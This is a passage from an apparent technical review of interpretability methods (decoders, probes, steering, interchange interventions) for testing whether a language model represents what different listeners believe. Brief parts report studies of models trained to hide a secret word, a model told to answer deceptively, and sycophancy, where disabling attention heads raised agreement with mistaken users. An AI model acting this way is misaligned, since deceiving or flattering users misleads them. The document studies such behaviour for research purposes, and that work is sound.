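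Activation oracles are decoders with broader training. Anthropic trained them to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the text before or after a given token. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests, which included finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but not say.

Their flexibility is also a weakness. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself. In the organiser's case, the hidden state might contain "Ben agreed on the café" and "Ben missed the call" as separate facts, and the oracle could infer what Ben expects even if the model never had. The fair comparison is therefore with a text reader that can also combine facts.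 That reader scores 100%, so the oracle cannot score higher.

Natural language autoencoders need no labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original state h and the rebuilt one:

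L = average of ‖h − rebuilt(description of h)‖²

The rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which helped the researchers find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

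The descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. A good overall reconstruction is weak evidence that any single detail is right. The place Ben expects may account for a tiny part of the variation in a hidden state, so the description could omit it or get it wrong with almost no effect on L.

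Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) challenge such methods most directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They took questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses, and gave a model the original text without any hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only model averaged 64%, the same as the decoder from *LatentQA*. With Ministral-8B, it averaged 68% and the decoder 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states. Answering from the reconstruction alone matched or beat the decoder on four of six kinds of question. A decoder could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

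To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of made-up people with made-up countries, foods and games. The decoder, which hadn't seen the biographies, got none of these attributes right. They then reversed the setup, training only the decoder on the biographies. It named 12% to 45% of the attributes correctly, depending on the kind of attribute, although the model it was supposed to describe hadn't been trained on them.

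These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and methods that predate activation oracles, so the results may not carry over fully. Anthropic's oracles found secret words that weren't in the prompt, so they couldn't have been restating it. But those words came from further training, while Ben's belief depends entirely on the prompt. A decoder that reports his belief may therefore still be restating the prompt.

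Two checks would make a decoder's answers about Ben more informative. The first is to give the decoder a hidden state from a token before the prompt mentions Ben's agreement. Nobody can tell at that point where he expects to go, so a decoder that confidently names a place has no basis for its answer. The second is to use prompts where the model is wrong about Ben, for instance where it answers that he expects the library although he agreed on the café. A decoder that only restates the prompt should report the café, while one that recovers the model's view should report the library. Since a decoder usually starts as a copy of the model it describes, it may make the same mistake by itself. The researcher should therefore also give it the prompt as text, and keep only the cases in which it then answers "café".

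## What differences between audiences show

Llama-2-13B-Chat, an open model from 2023, writes differently when told its partner is human than when told its partner is an AI. Metzgar's unpublished Princeton University slides, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, describe 2,000 five-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The prompt told the copy under study that it was speaking to Gregory or Rebecca, "a human", or to ChatGPT or GPT-4, "an AI". In another 2,000 conversations, "a human" or "an AI" was only a meaningless codeword for the session.

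| What Metzgar measured | Partner label | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of the model's writing that differed | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Probe accuracy, best layer | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Probe accuracy, average of 41 layers | 73.6% | 51.7% |

The model asked more questions, referred more to mental states and used more fillers when its partner was labelled human, and was more polite and more positive when its partner was labelled AI. The probes read the token just before the model's reply. Guessing would score 50%.

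The codeword control shows that the words "a human" somewhere in the prompt aren't enough for a probe to succeed. But the control also removed the four names, any mention of a partner, and the differences in style, so it can't show which of these the probe relied on. By the time the probe read the partner-label conversations, they already contained more questions or more polite phrases, and a classifier given only the text might have predicted the label from those.

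The partner-label probe's accuracy in the first layer suggests that style played a part. The probe beat chance in all 41 layers, including the first, which is the input to the network. A state there depends only on the token itself, so the probe would have scored 50% if it had always read the same token. The token probably varied, perhaps because the two kinds of conversation tended to end differently.

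Models also differ in the style they use with each label. In *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, GPT-3.5-turbo, like Llama, asked human-labelled partners more questions, but it was more polite to them, whereas Llama was less polite.

### Whether the label is a belief

Metzgar next added the probe's weights to the model's hidden states in 15 layers while it answered 60 questions. Pushing the model towards "human" rather than "AI" changed 13 of 21 measures, 11 of which had differed in the same way in the original conversations. When the model was pushed towards "human" and asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, it filled its answer with "you know" and "\*giggle\*". The probe's direction therefore affects what the model writes, but it could represent a chatty style just as well as a human partner.

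Metzgar used a concept-alignment test to examine what the direction might mean. For each of ten mental topics, such as emotions or attention, Metzgar wrote 40 prompts about a human and 40 matched prompts about an AI. In one pair, a human takes a deep breath to calm down and an AI runs a cooldown routine. Metzgar took the difference between the model's states for the two sets as a concept direction and compared it with the probe's weights. All ten mental topics aligned with the probe more closely than two controls did. One control contrasted cells repairing a wound with software repairing a module, and the other round shapes with angular ones. Formality, expertise and helpfulness each differed reliably from only one of the controls.

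Metzgar concludes that the model's representation of its partner contains information specifically about minds. Even if that is right, the information is about what kind of mind the partner has, such as whether it can feel or pay attention, and not about what the partner believes. The prompts never gave Gregory a belief that ChatGPT lacked, or varied Gregory's beliefs between conversations, so a Gregory who expected the library would have had the same label as one who expected the café.

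The model may assume that humans and AIs tend to know different things. But it would then assume the same things about every partner with the same label, so this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the label. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interlocutor awareness" for a model's ability to identify its conversation partner and adapt to the partner's characteristics. Metzgar's results are good evidence that Llama adapts in this way. To find out whether a model represents what Ana and Ben believe, the researcher needs tests that change their beliefs while keeping their labels the same.

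### Testing on new names and scenarios

A probe trained on four partner names may have learned little more than those names. If it detects whether the partner is human, it should classify new names such as Priya and Watson as accurately as the training names Gregory and GPT-4. Metzgar reports no such test, although the slides list 14 human names and 14 AI names for a separate analysis, and all of them except ChatGPT would be new to the probe.

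Researchers can test a probe for listener beliefs in increasingly hard steps, first on new scenarios with familiar names, then on new names, and then on a different kind of listener. For example, the organiser could have agreed on the café with an AI scheduling assistant instead of with Ben. A probe trained only on human listeners should still output "café" if it detects what the listener expects. If it detects something about particular people, its accuracy should fall towards 50%.

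Every version of a test scenario has to stay out of the training data. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) follows this rule for an agent navigating a grid with a key and a door. It assigns 80% of the distinct situations to training and the rest to testing, so no situation occurs in both sets.

A probe that scores almost perfectly on prompts like those it was trained on can still do badly on other kinds. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. (Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and weights every category equally.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit cues. Part of the drop to 0.43 may come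 from the labels, because those for natural conversations were the model's own inferences about the user. Still, probes trained only on statements like "The organiser agreed with Ben on the café" will probably do worse on prompts where the model has to infer Ben's belief from events. Training on prompts that describe events and testing on stated agreements may work better.

### Swapping the two histories

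The researcher can swap what Ana and Ben were told without adding or removing a word. Suppose the prompt says that the organiser agreed with Ana on the library, not the café, and then that the organiser agreed with Ben on the café, not the library. Swapping either the places or the names swaps their beliefs. Swapping both only reverses the order of the sentences, so the beliefs stay the same.

| Edit | The sentences now say | Ben expects | Place agreed in the second sentence |
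|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana library, Ben café | café | café |
| Exchange the places | Ana café, Ben library | library | library |
| Exchange the names | Ben library, Ana café | library | café |
| Exchange both | Ben café, Ana library | café | library |

A probe for Ben's belief should follow the third column, and a probe for Ana's should give the other place in every row. A probe for the actual place should give the same output throughout, because the edits don't change the booking. If the probe for Ben has instead learned to find the place named in the second sentence, it will be right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. The researcher should count a success only when the probe is right in all four rows, which guessing would achieve about 6% of the time.

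Models' answers can closely follow a change in what a character has seen, as they did when Steele and colleagues switched which painter a character had watched. A probe could still fail on the same prompts.

### Telling only one listener

Suppose Ana and Ben have both agreed on the café, and the prompt adds this sentence:

> The organiser has since told Ana, but not Ben, that the place is now the library, not the café.

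A second version swaps the two names. In both versions the meeting is at the library and the last sentence contains the same words, so the two differ only in who knows about the change.

The probe's raw output, w · h + b, is a better measure of how far a reading moves than its probability, which hardly changes near 0 or 1. In a constructed example, the probes for Ana and Ben both give −3 before the notice, a probability of about 5% for the library. After Ana hears of the change, her reading rises by 5 to +2 (88%), while Ben's rises by only 0.3 to −2.7 (6%). If both had risen to +2, the probes would probably be detecting the latest place announced.

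The researcher should also add a notice unrelated to the place, such as telling Ana that there will be coffee. Neither reading should change much.

Steele and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o-mini's answers. The prompt gave the colour a character believed an object to be, then described somebody painting it another colour. The model reported the new colour as the character's belief in 91.2% of cases where the character could see the change, and the original colour in 83.8% of cases where the character couldn't. A model can therefore wrongly attribute the new belief to a listener who doesn't know about the change. If the probe's reading for Ben changes when only Ana hears the news, the researcher should ask the model where Ben will go before concluding that the probe is at fault.

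### Reading both beliefs from one hidden state

On disagreement trials, a hidden state that contains only one listener's view can't give the right answer for both. The researcher runs the separate probes for Ana and Ben on the same hidden state and counts a trial as correct only if both probes are right, so guessing would score 25%.

Suppose the state contains only the addressee's belief, or a single view that the model has adopted. Each probe does best by reporting that view, so both name the same place. Since Ana and Ben expect different places, exactly one probe is right on every trial. Each probe scores 50%, as it would by guessing, but the two are never right on the same trial. Joint accuracy near zero therefore indicates a single shared view, while joint accuracy near 25% is more consistent with no information.

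The joint score is also worth reporting when both probes do well. If each is right on 80% of disagreement trials, both could be right on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap.

This test works best at the end of a message that both listeners will read. When the model writes to Ben alone, it doesn't need to retrieve Ana's belief, so a low joint score at the last token before the message is weak evidence that the model can't represent both beliefs.

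### Comparing the directions

Each linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The researcher can compare the direction for Ben's belief with directions for the addressee, the style of the message and the actual place. The usual measure is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the model represents Ben's belief separately from the other three, the cosines should be close to 0.

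How close to zero the cosine between the belief and label directions must be depends on how reliably the researcher has measured the belief direction. In a space of 5,120 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is within 0.03 of zero about 95% of the time, so even a cosine of 0.1 can be meaningful. Training the belief probe twice, on separate halves of the scenarios, gives a better reference. If the two versions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and 0.05 with the label direction, belief and label are plausibly distinct. If the two versions have a cosine of only 0.06 with each other, the belief direction has been measured too unreliably for the comparison with the label to be informative.

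Different properties can also share a direction because they go together in the data. In the study of user models, the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style had an average cosine of 0.91. The paper concludes that the model organises these traits along one axis. But more than half of the conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, so the users with bad intentions may mostly have been the ones who seemed hostile. The organiser's balanced prompts avoid this overlap for beliefs, labels and places, and the researcher has to balance style too.

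A cosine also doesn't measure how much two representations overlap in use. Steele and colleagues found one set of eight directions that controlled stated beliefs and another that controlled inferred ones. Only three directions in each set had a match in the other, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. But in models without instruction training, each set kept most of its effect when they applied it to the other kind of belief.

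Removing a direction is therefore a useful second check. If u is the label direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · u) u

is the hidden state without its component along u. The researcher does this for the label, style and place directions, and then trains a new belief probe on what is left. A probe for Ben's belief should lose little accuracy, while one that had learned his label should fall to chance.

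The result can depend on the token at which the directions are compared. Steele and colleagues' results suggest that a model stores believed and real places in the same way until it has to use one of them. If so, the directions could be similar at the word "café" and still differ at the end of the prompt.

### Why average states are weak evidence

A simpler analysis would average the hidden states separately for messages to Ana and messages to Ben, then measure the distance between the two averages. In the balanced prompts, each group contains every belief equally often, so any linear effects of belief on the states cancel out and this analysis can't detect them. Any remaining distance comes from the name, something associated with it, or chance. If Ana always expected the library and Ben always expected the café, the averages would differ, but the researcher couldn't tell whether the names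 or the beliefs caused the difference.

Another problem with the cosine between average states is that hidden states from the same model tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that average cosines in typical models were far higher than those between random vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced much of this similarity to a few of the numbers in each state, which dominate the cosine between any two tokens. In the study of user models, even the short vectors trained to describe users had an average cosine of 0.89 to 0.92 with their overall mean, depending on the model.

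States can have a high cosine similarity and still differ consistently with what the listener believes. Suppose every state has a shared part of length 10, plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that points one way if Ben expects the library and the opposite way if he expects the café. The cosine between the two kinds of state is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98, but a linear probe could separate them perfectly.

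Subtracting the overall average from every state removes the part they share. But if there are only two groups of equal size, their averages will then always point in opposite directions, so the cosine between them is −1 whether the groups differ in beliefs, names or random noise.

### What different patterns of results support

The table gives constructed scores, as percentages, for seven possible outcomes. The first four columns are for the separate belief probes. The "told / other" column gives accuracy for the listener who heard of the change and for the one who didn't. The "both at once" column uses disagreement trials. The sixth column gives the score after removing the label, style and place directions. All scores are for familiar names except those in the new-names column.

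| Familiar names | New names | Histories swapped | Told / other | Both at once | Directions removed | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 90 | 89 | 88 / 87 | 81 | 89 | The states contain a separate belief for each listener. |
| 97 | 50 | 3 | 3 / 97 | 50 | 50 | The probe learned names from unbalanced training prompts. |
| 90 | 52 | 88 | 86 / 87 | 77 | 87 | The probe reads beliefs for familiar listeners only. |
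| 90 | 88 | 50 | 52 / 51 | 49 | 86 | The probe reads the place in one fixed position. |
| 91 | 89 | 88 | 89 / 12 | 79 | 86 | The probe applies news for one listener to both. |
| 75 | 74 | 50 | 51 / 49 | 2 | 73 | The state contains one view at a time. |
| 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 / 51 | 25 | 50 | The probes found no usable information here. |

A probe that succeeds only on familiar names, as in the third row, still passes the swap test, so it hasn't just matched each name with a place. But it may have learned a separate rule for each name or recognised sentences from its training prompts. The researcher should add more names to the training set and try again before concluding that the model has no general representation. If the score on new names rises as the training names become more varied, the original probe was too narrow.

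The result in the fourth row can occur when the training and test scenarios always introduce Ana before Ben. The high score on new names then shows only that the order stayed the same. In the fifth row, the probes distinguish the listeners until the notice arrives, so they would have scored perfectly in a study without it.

Real results will be less clear-cut. A score of 65% on new names could mean that the probe works for only some names or works weakly for all of them. You could tell which from the scores for individual scenarios. Even the result in the first row doesn't establish that the model uses these beliefs when it writes.

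### Correcting for many layers and tokens

The more layers a researcher tests, the more likely one is to do well by luck. In Metzgar's codeword control, the best of 41 layers was right on 220 of the 400 test conversations (55.0%). Guessing does at least that well about 3% of the time, so this layer would pass the usual 5% threshold if it were the only one tested. If the 41 layers were independent, guessing would produce about one such result on average.

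Metzgar corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the layers declared successful. The usual procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

Here k is the rank, m is the number of tests and q is the share of false positives the researcher will accept. That layer and all those ranked above it pass. With 41 layers and q at 0.05, a p-value of 0.026 passes only if at least 21 other layers have p-values as low or lower. After the correction, none of the codeword layers beat chance and all the partner-label layers did.

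The organiser's experiment may involve more tests, since four tokens in a 32-layer model give 128 probes. About six would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and their scores rise and fall together because each layer adds to the state from the layer before. A shuffling test accounts for both. The researcher picks some scenarios at random, swaps the labels "library" and "café" throughout each of them, retrains all 128 probes and records the best score, then repeats this many times. The real best score should beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Twelve scenarios are enough for this test, because they allow 2,048 different arrangements, not counting mirror images.

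This correction is needed for a map of where the belief appears, but not for a single score from held-out scenarios when the researcher chose the layer using only the training data. Combining neighbouring tokens also reduces the number of tests. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* joins the states of three tokens into one input of 8,640 numbers, though the probe then has three times as many weights to fit.

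If a probe must pass all five tests, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because it would have to pass every one by chance, but a correction is needed if researchers run five tests and report whichever one succeeds.

### What a failed probe allows one to say

The probe's 55.0% in Metzgar's control shows only that a linear classifier trained on 1,600 conversations couldn't recover the codeword from that token. It doesn't show that Llama had lost access to the codeword, which was still in the prompt and which the model could presumably have repeated if asked.

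A failure to find Ben's belief is also limited evidence. If the model sends him the right message in every cell and order, information about his agreement must have reached the output, because the rest of the prompt doesn't determine the answer. The probes may have read the wrong token, or the model may have kept only whether his place matched the booking.

A researcher can make a null result more informative by training a second probe on the same states to detect something they should contain, such as the addressee's name. If that probe fails too, the problem is probably in the procedure. A narrow uncertainty interval also makes a null result more informative. A score of 51% rules out all but a very weak linear signal for this kind of probe if the interval runs from 48% to 54%, but not if it runs from 40% to 62%.

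A probe can also score low because the prompts don't contain the answer, so the researcher should compare its score with the ceiling, the best score possible from the information in the prompts. If the ceiling is only 60%, a probe at 58% has recovered most of what was available above chance. But Garg warns that setting the ceiling too low makes a probe look better than it is.

A null result from a weak model is even harder to interpret. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probes for characters' beliefs in the Pythia models did not score clearly higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The models may not have represented those beliefs, or may have represented them too weakly for the probes to detect.

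A small neural network may succeed where a linear probe fails. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses a small network to read the agent's position on the grid, and linear probes to read whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. But a network could work out Ben's belief by combining the planned message with the actual place, so its success wouldn't show that the state contained his belief.

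If linear probes fail at all four reading points, the researcher can report that the probes did not recover Ben's belief at those tokens in any layer, and give the number of scenarios and the upper end of the interval for accuracy. To claim that the model does not represent his belief at all, the researcher would have to rule out every other token and every other form the information could take.

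## Changing the representation to see whether the model uses it

To find out whether the model uses its representation of Ana's belief, the researcher has to change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the message changes.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Later layers respond to a hidden state only along certain directions. Suppose the rest of the model depends on a state h only through the number r · h, where r is a fixed list of weights. Adding a vector v to h changes that number by r · v, which is zero if v is perpendicular to r, no matter how long v is. A probe can use any direction, including those perpendicular to r, so it could recover Ana's belief perfectly from a part of the state that has no effect on the message. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal and argues that a probe combined with an intervention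 is a stronger test than either alone.

A probe can pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this with a published probe for truth in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its hidden states into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state by the few features active in it. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets from the probe's list alone and 1% for random sets.

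### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + a‖h‖u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and a is the strength. If the state has length 50 and a is 0.1, the push has length 5. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this form because the same strength then means roughly the same thing in models whose hidden states differ greatly in size. To steer Ana's belief, the researcher can proceed as follows:

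1. Compute a direction for "Ana expects the library" from the training scenarios.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and add the push at one token and layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record the message and the margin between "Come" and "The", the first words of the two messages.
4. Repeat with the push reversed, at several strengths and layers.

The direction u can be the probe's list of weights or the mean difference, which is the average state when Ana expects the library minus the average when she expects the café. These can point in different directions. Suppose the first number in a state is Ana's belief plus the formality of the prompt, and the second is the formality alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). When Ana's belief changes, only the first number changes, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). Pushing the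 state along the probe's direction would change the formality too.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, got the opposite result when steering a model's representation of a sender's wishes. The mean difference failed at layer 24, while the probe's weights worked at layer 30. Kwon didn't test the mean difference at layer 30 or the probe's weights at layer 24, so the layer may explain the result. The researcher should try both directions for Ana's belief.

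The best layer is also hard to predict. In the six models Kwon tested, it was between 57% and 85% of the way through the network. Researchers therefore have to choose the layer and strength using one set of scenarios and measure the effect on another, as Kwon did for two of the models.

### Copying a state from a matched prompt

An interchange intervention replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one token position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt and replaces the state at the same position and layer with the saved one before the remaining layers run. The researcher doesn't have to choose how strongly to change the state, because the model produced the replacement itself.

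However, a whole hidden state can carry much more than Ana's belief. Suppose that in the base prompt Ana expects the library and the meeting is there, so the right message to her is "Come to the place we agreed on". In the source prompt she expects the café, so the right message is "The place has changed; call me". If copying the state at the last token makes the model write that the place has changed, the state may have carried her belief, or only the message planned for the source prompt. Three source prompts can separate these possibilities. The last three columns give the message the model should write after the copy:

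| Source prompt | Message in the source | State carries Ana's belief | State carries the actual place | State carries the planned message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana expects café, meeting at library | changed | changed | agreed | changed |
| Ana expects library, meeting at café | changed | agreed | changed | changed |
| Ana expects café, meeting at café | agreed | changed | changed | agreed |

In the bottom row, a copied belief should produce a message that is right in neither prompt. Prakash and colleagues used a similar prediction in an experiment where Llama named a drink that was the answer to neither story. Their measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the model gives the output the hypothesis predicts. The researcher can make this measure stricter by requiring the predicted output for all three sources. Random choices between the two messages would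 meet that requirement one time in eight.

A state that carried both Ana's belief and the actual place would give the same results as one that carried the planned message. To copy only the belief, the researcher can replace just the part of the state that lies along u:

h′ = h + (u · s − u · h) u

where s is the state from the source prompt. The new state matches the source along u and the base prompt in every perpendicular direction.

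The choice of token matters here too. Replacing the states at every word of the sentence about Ana's agreement, before the first layer, would just rewrite the sentence, so we would learn no more than we would by editing the prompt. It is better to replace the state at "Ana" in "Write to Ana", because any difference between the two states there must come from earlier sentences.

### The change that singles out a listener belief

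Suppose Ana expects to meet at the café, and the researcher shifts the model's representation of her belief towards the library. If the meeting is at the library, the message to her should switch from "The place has changed; call me" to "Come to the place we agreed on". If the meeting is at the café, it should switch the other way. The message to Ben and the answer to "Where will the meeting be?" should stay the same. A direction that merely favours the words "has changed" would make that message more likely wherever the meeting is.

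To measure this, let d₁ be the change in the margin for "Come" over "The" when the meeting is at the library, and d₂ the change when it is at the café. The researcher can split these into a belief effect, B, and a wording effect, W:

B = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

W = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

In a constructed example, the margin before the push is −4 when the meeting is at the library and +4 when it is at the café. After the push, the margins are +3 and −2. The changes are +7 and −6, so B is 6.5 and W is 0.5. A specificity score can then compare the belief effect with everything else that changed:

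S = B / (|B| + |W| + O + P)

O is the average size of the change in the margin for messages to Ben. P is the average size of the change in the margin between "library" and "café" when the model outputs the meeting place. S is 1 if the push has only the predicted effect, 0 if it has no belief effect, and negative if the belief effect is reversed.

| Direction pushed along | d₁ | d₂ | B | W | O | P | S |
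|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief | +7 | −6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| The addressee's belief | +7 | −6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| The words "has changed" | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The actual place | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| A random direction | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The score of 0.48 for the addressee's belief is hard to interpret because, by the last token, the model may have retrieved only the belief it needs, in the same form for either listener. Changing that representation would then also change the message to Ben, even though the model does use listener beliefs. The researcher can check this by computing O and the belief effect for Ben separately, and by intervening on Ana's sentence, before the prompt names the addressee, rather than at the last token.

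The random direction scores 0.50 despite having almost no effect, because S is a ratio. The researcher should always report B alongside it.

This prediction also limits which layers are worth steering. After the last layer, the model computes the logit for each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by fixed weights. Steering there shifts the margin by roughly the same amount wherever the meeting is, so it can't produce opposite effects. We have to steer before the model has finished comparing what Ana expects with what the organiser booked.

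### What published interventions have found

No published study appears to have tested this prediction for a listener's belief. The closest is the work of Zhu and colleagues, who steered Mistral-7B while it answered questions about characters such as Noor. They chose the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each one by

α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and α is the strength. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character believed.

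| Direction | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| The statement is true for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| The statement is false in fact | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Both: true for the character, false in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The joint direction doubled accuracy when the character had missed the change, but the direction for the character's view alone didn't help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's strong representation of the facts may have outweighed it. They found the joint direction using questions about belief, but it also worked on questions about what the character would do, raising accuracy from 30% to 40% when the character had missed the change.

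Steering also lowered accuracy when the character had seen the change. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% for missed changes but fell from 73% to 63% for seen ones. The share of stories it got right in both versions barely moved, from 37% to 38%. In that model, at least, steering mostly pushed answers towards the outdated view, whether or not the character held it. A similar direction in the organiser's prompts would represent a mismatch between Ana's belief and the booking. Steering with it would make "The place has changed; call me" more likely wherever the meeting was, so it would fail the test of opposite effects.

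Steering works well on a model's representation of its user. Chen and colleagues added their probes' weights to ten layers of Llama-2-Chat-13B, at a strength of 8, for every token of the reply. For each user attribute, they asked 30 questions twice, steering the model in opposite directions, and GPT-4 could tell which reply suited which kind of user in at least 93% of cases. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights without steering, but claimed there were no direct flights when steered towards low status.

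In some of these successes, GPT-4 could have picked the right reply by its style rather than its advice. For example, a push towards "adolescent" produced replies that opened with "Hey there!" and contained emoji. The test also measured only whether the replies differed as intended, not whether anything else had changed.

Kwon's study is closer to the organiser's task, because it concerns what a particular sender wants from a reply. It uses 60 pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, but an earlier sentence implies that the sender wants recognition in one and criticism in the other. A probe at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B distinguished the two kinds of message perfectly, but the model offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition.

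| Layer steered | Probe accuracy | Replies that respected a wish for recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% |
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

The wish was therefore decodable several layers before steering had any effect. Kwon points out that this delay is common even for information that models act on, so it doesn't establish that the model ignored the wish at layer 24.

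The same steering also reduced feedback for people who had asked for it, from 77% of replies to 7% in one Qwen model. The model may have changed its view of what the sender wants, or it may have become less willing to criticise in general, and we can't tell which from the replies alone. Kwon argues for the first explanation because the steering direction was nearly perpendicular to one that separated replies with feedback from those without. The organiser's prompts allow a more direct test, because the same change in Ana's belief requires different messages in different places.

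Researchers can also disable part of a model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pandey ranked the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B twice, once by how much their outputs differed between correct and mistaken user opinions, and once by how much they differed between true and false statements. Thirteen heads were in the top 15 of both lists. Setting their outputs to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

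One behaviour changed a lot while the model's view of the facts stayed nearly the same, which is the kind of selectivity the organiser's experiment needs. But the heads seem to carry a signal that a statement is wrong rather than a representation of what the user believes. In the organiser's prompts, the equivalent would be a signal that Ana's belief doesn't match the booking.

### Controls for size and for the audience label

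Almost any large push changes a model's output somewhat, so the researcher has to compare the belief direction with random directions of equal length. Kwon pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards a wish for criticism or a wish for recognition, and counted how many of 24 replies contained feedback in each case. With the learned direction, 14 more replies contained feedback when the push was towards criticism. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions was 13. For another pair of wishes, to have a difficulty heard or to have it solved, random directions did better than the learned one. Kwon reported that result as a failure, although a probe could recover those wishes too.

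Random directions are a fairly weak control because the model may hardly respond to most of them. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing random features barely changed the model's next-token predictions, while removing the features shared by the probe and the model changed them noticeably. Removing equal numbers of features, or applying pushes of equal length, can therefore disturb a model by very different amounts.

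Sadeghi and Becker address this by comparing directions at an equal side effect. They measure how much each push changes the model's predictions after neutral sentences:

K = average of Σᵥ p₀(v) ln [p₀(v) / p₁(v)]

p₀(v) is the probability the model gives token v without the push, p₁(v) is the probability with it, and the average is over the sentences. K is 0 if the push doesn't change these probabilities. The researcher can adjust the strength of the push in each direction so that every direction gives the same small K, then compare the directions' belief effects. Pushes with the same K on neutral sentences may still disrupt the organiser's task by different amounts, so O and P are still needed.

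The most important comparison is with the audience label. The researcher can push along the direction that separates messages to Ana from messages to Ben, or along one that separates human from AI partners, like the direction that changed Llama's style in Metzgar's experiment. Either push might make a freely written message friendlier, but it should not make "Come to the place we agreed on" more likely at one place and less likely at the other. If the label direction has nearly the same belief effect as the belief direction, the researcher has not separated the two. Directions for style and for the actual place need the same test, as does a direction trained on shuffled beliefs.

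An effect that always shifts answers in the same direction is a warning sign, though it can still be causal. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Removing the features clearly influenced the answers but did not make the model more accurate.

### Damage from strong pushes

Stronger steering often has a larger effect, until it starts to degrade the model's answers. At layer 30, Kwon's steering raised the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 82% at a strength of 0.5, and to 98% at 1.0. At 1.5, the replies became incoherent. Zhu and colleagues also found more invalid answers as they steered harder, which explains part of the fall in accuracy when the character had seen the change. At the strength they chose, Mistral's score on a broad knowledge test was nearly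 unchanged, at 57.7% compared with 57.5%.

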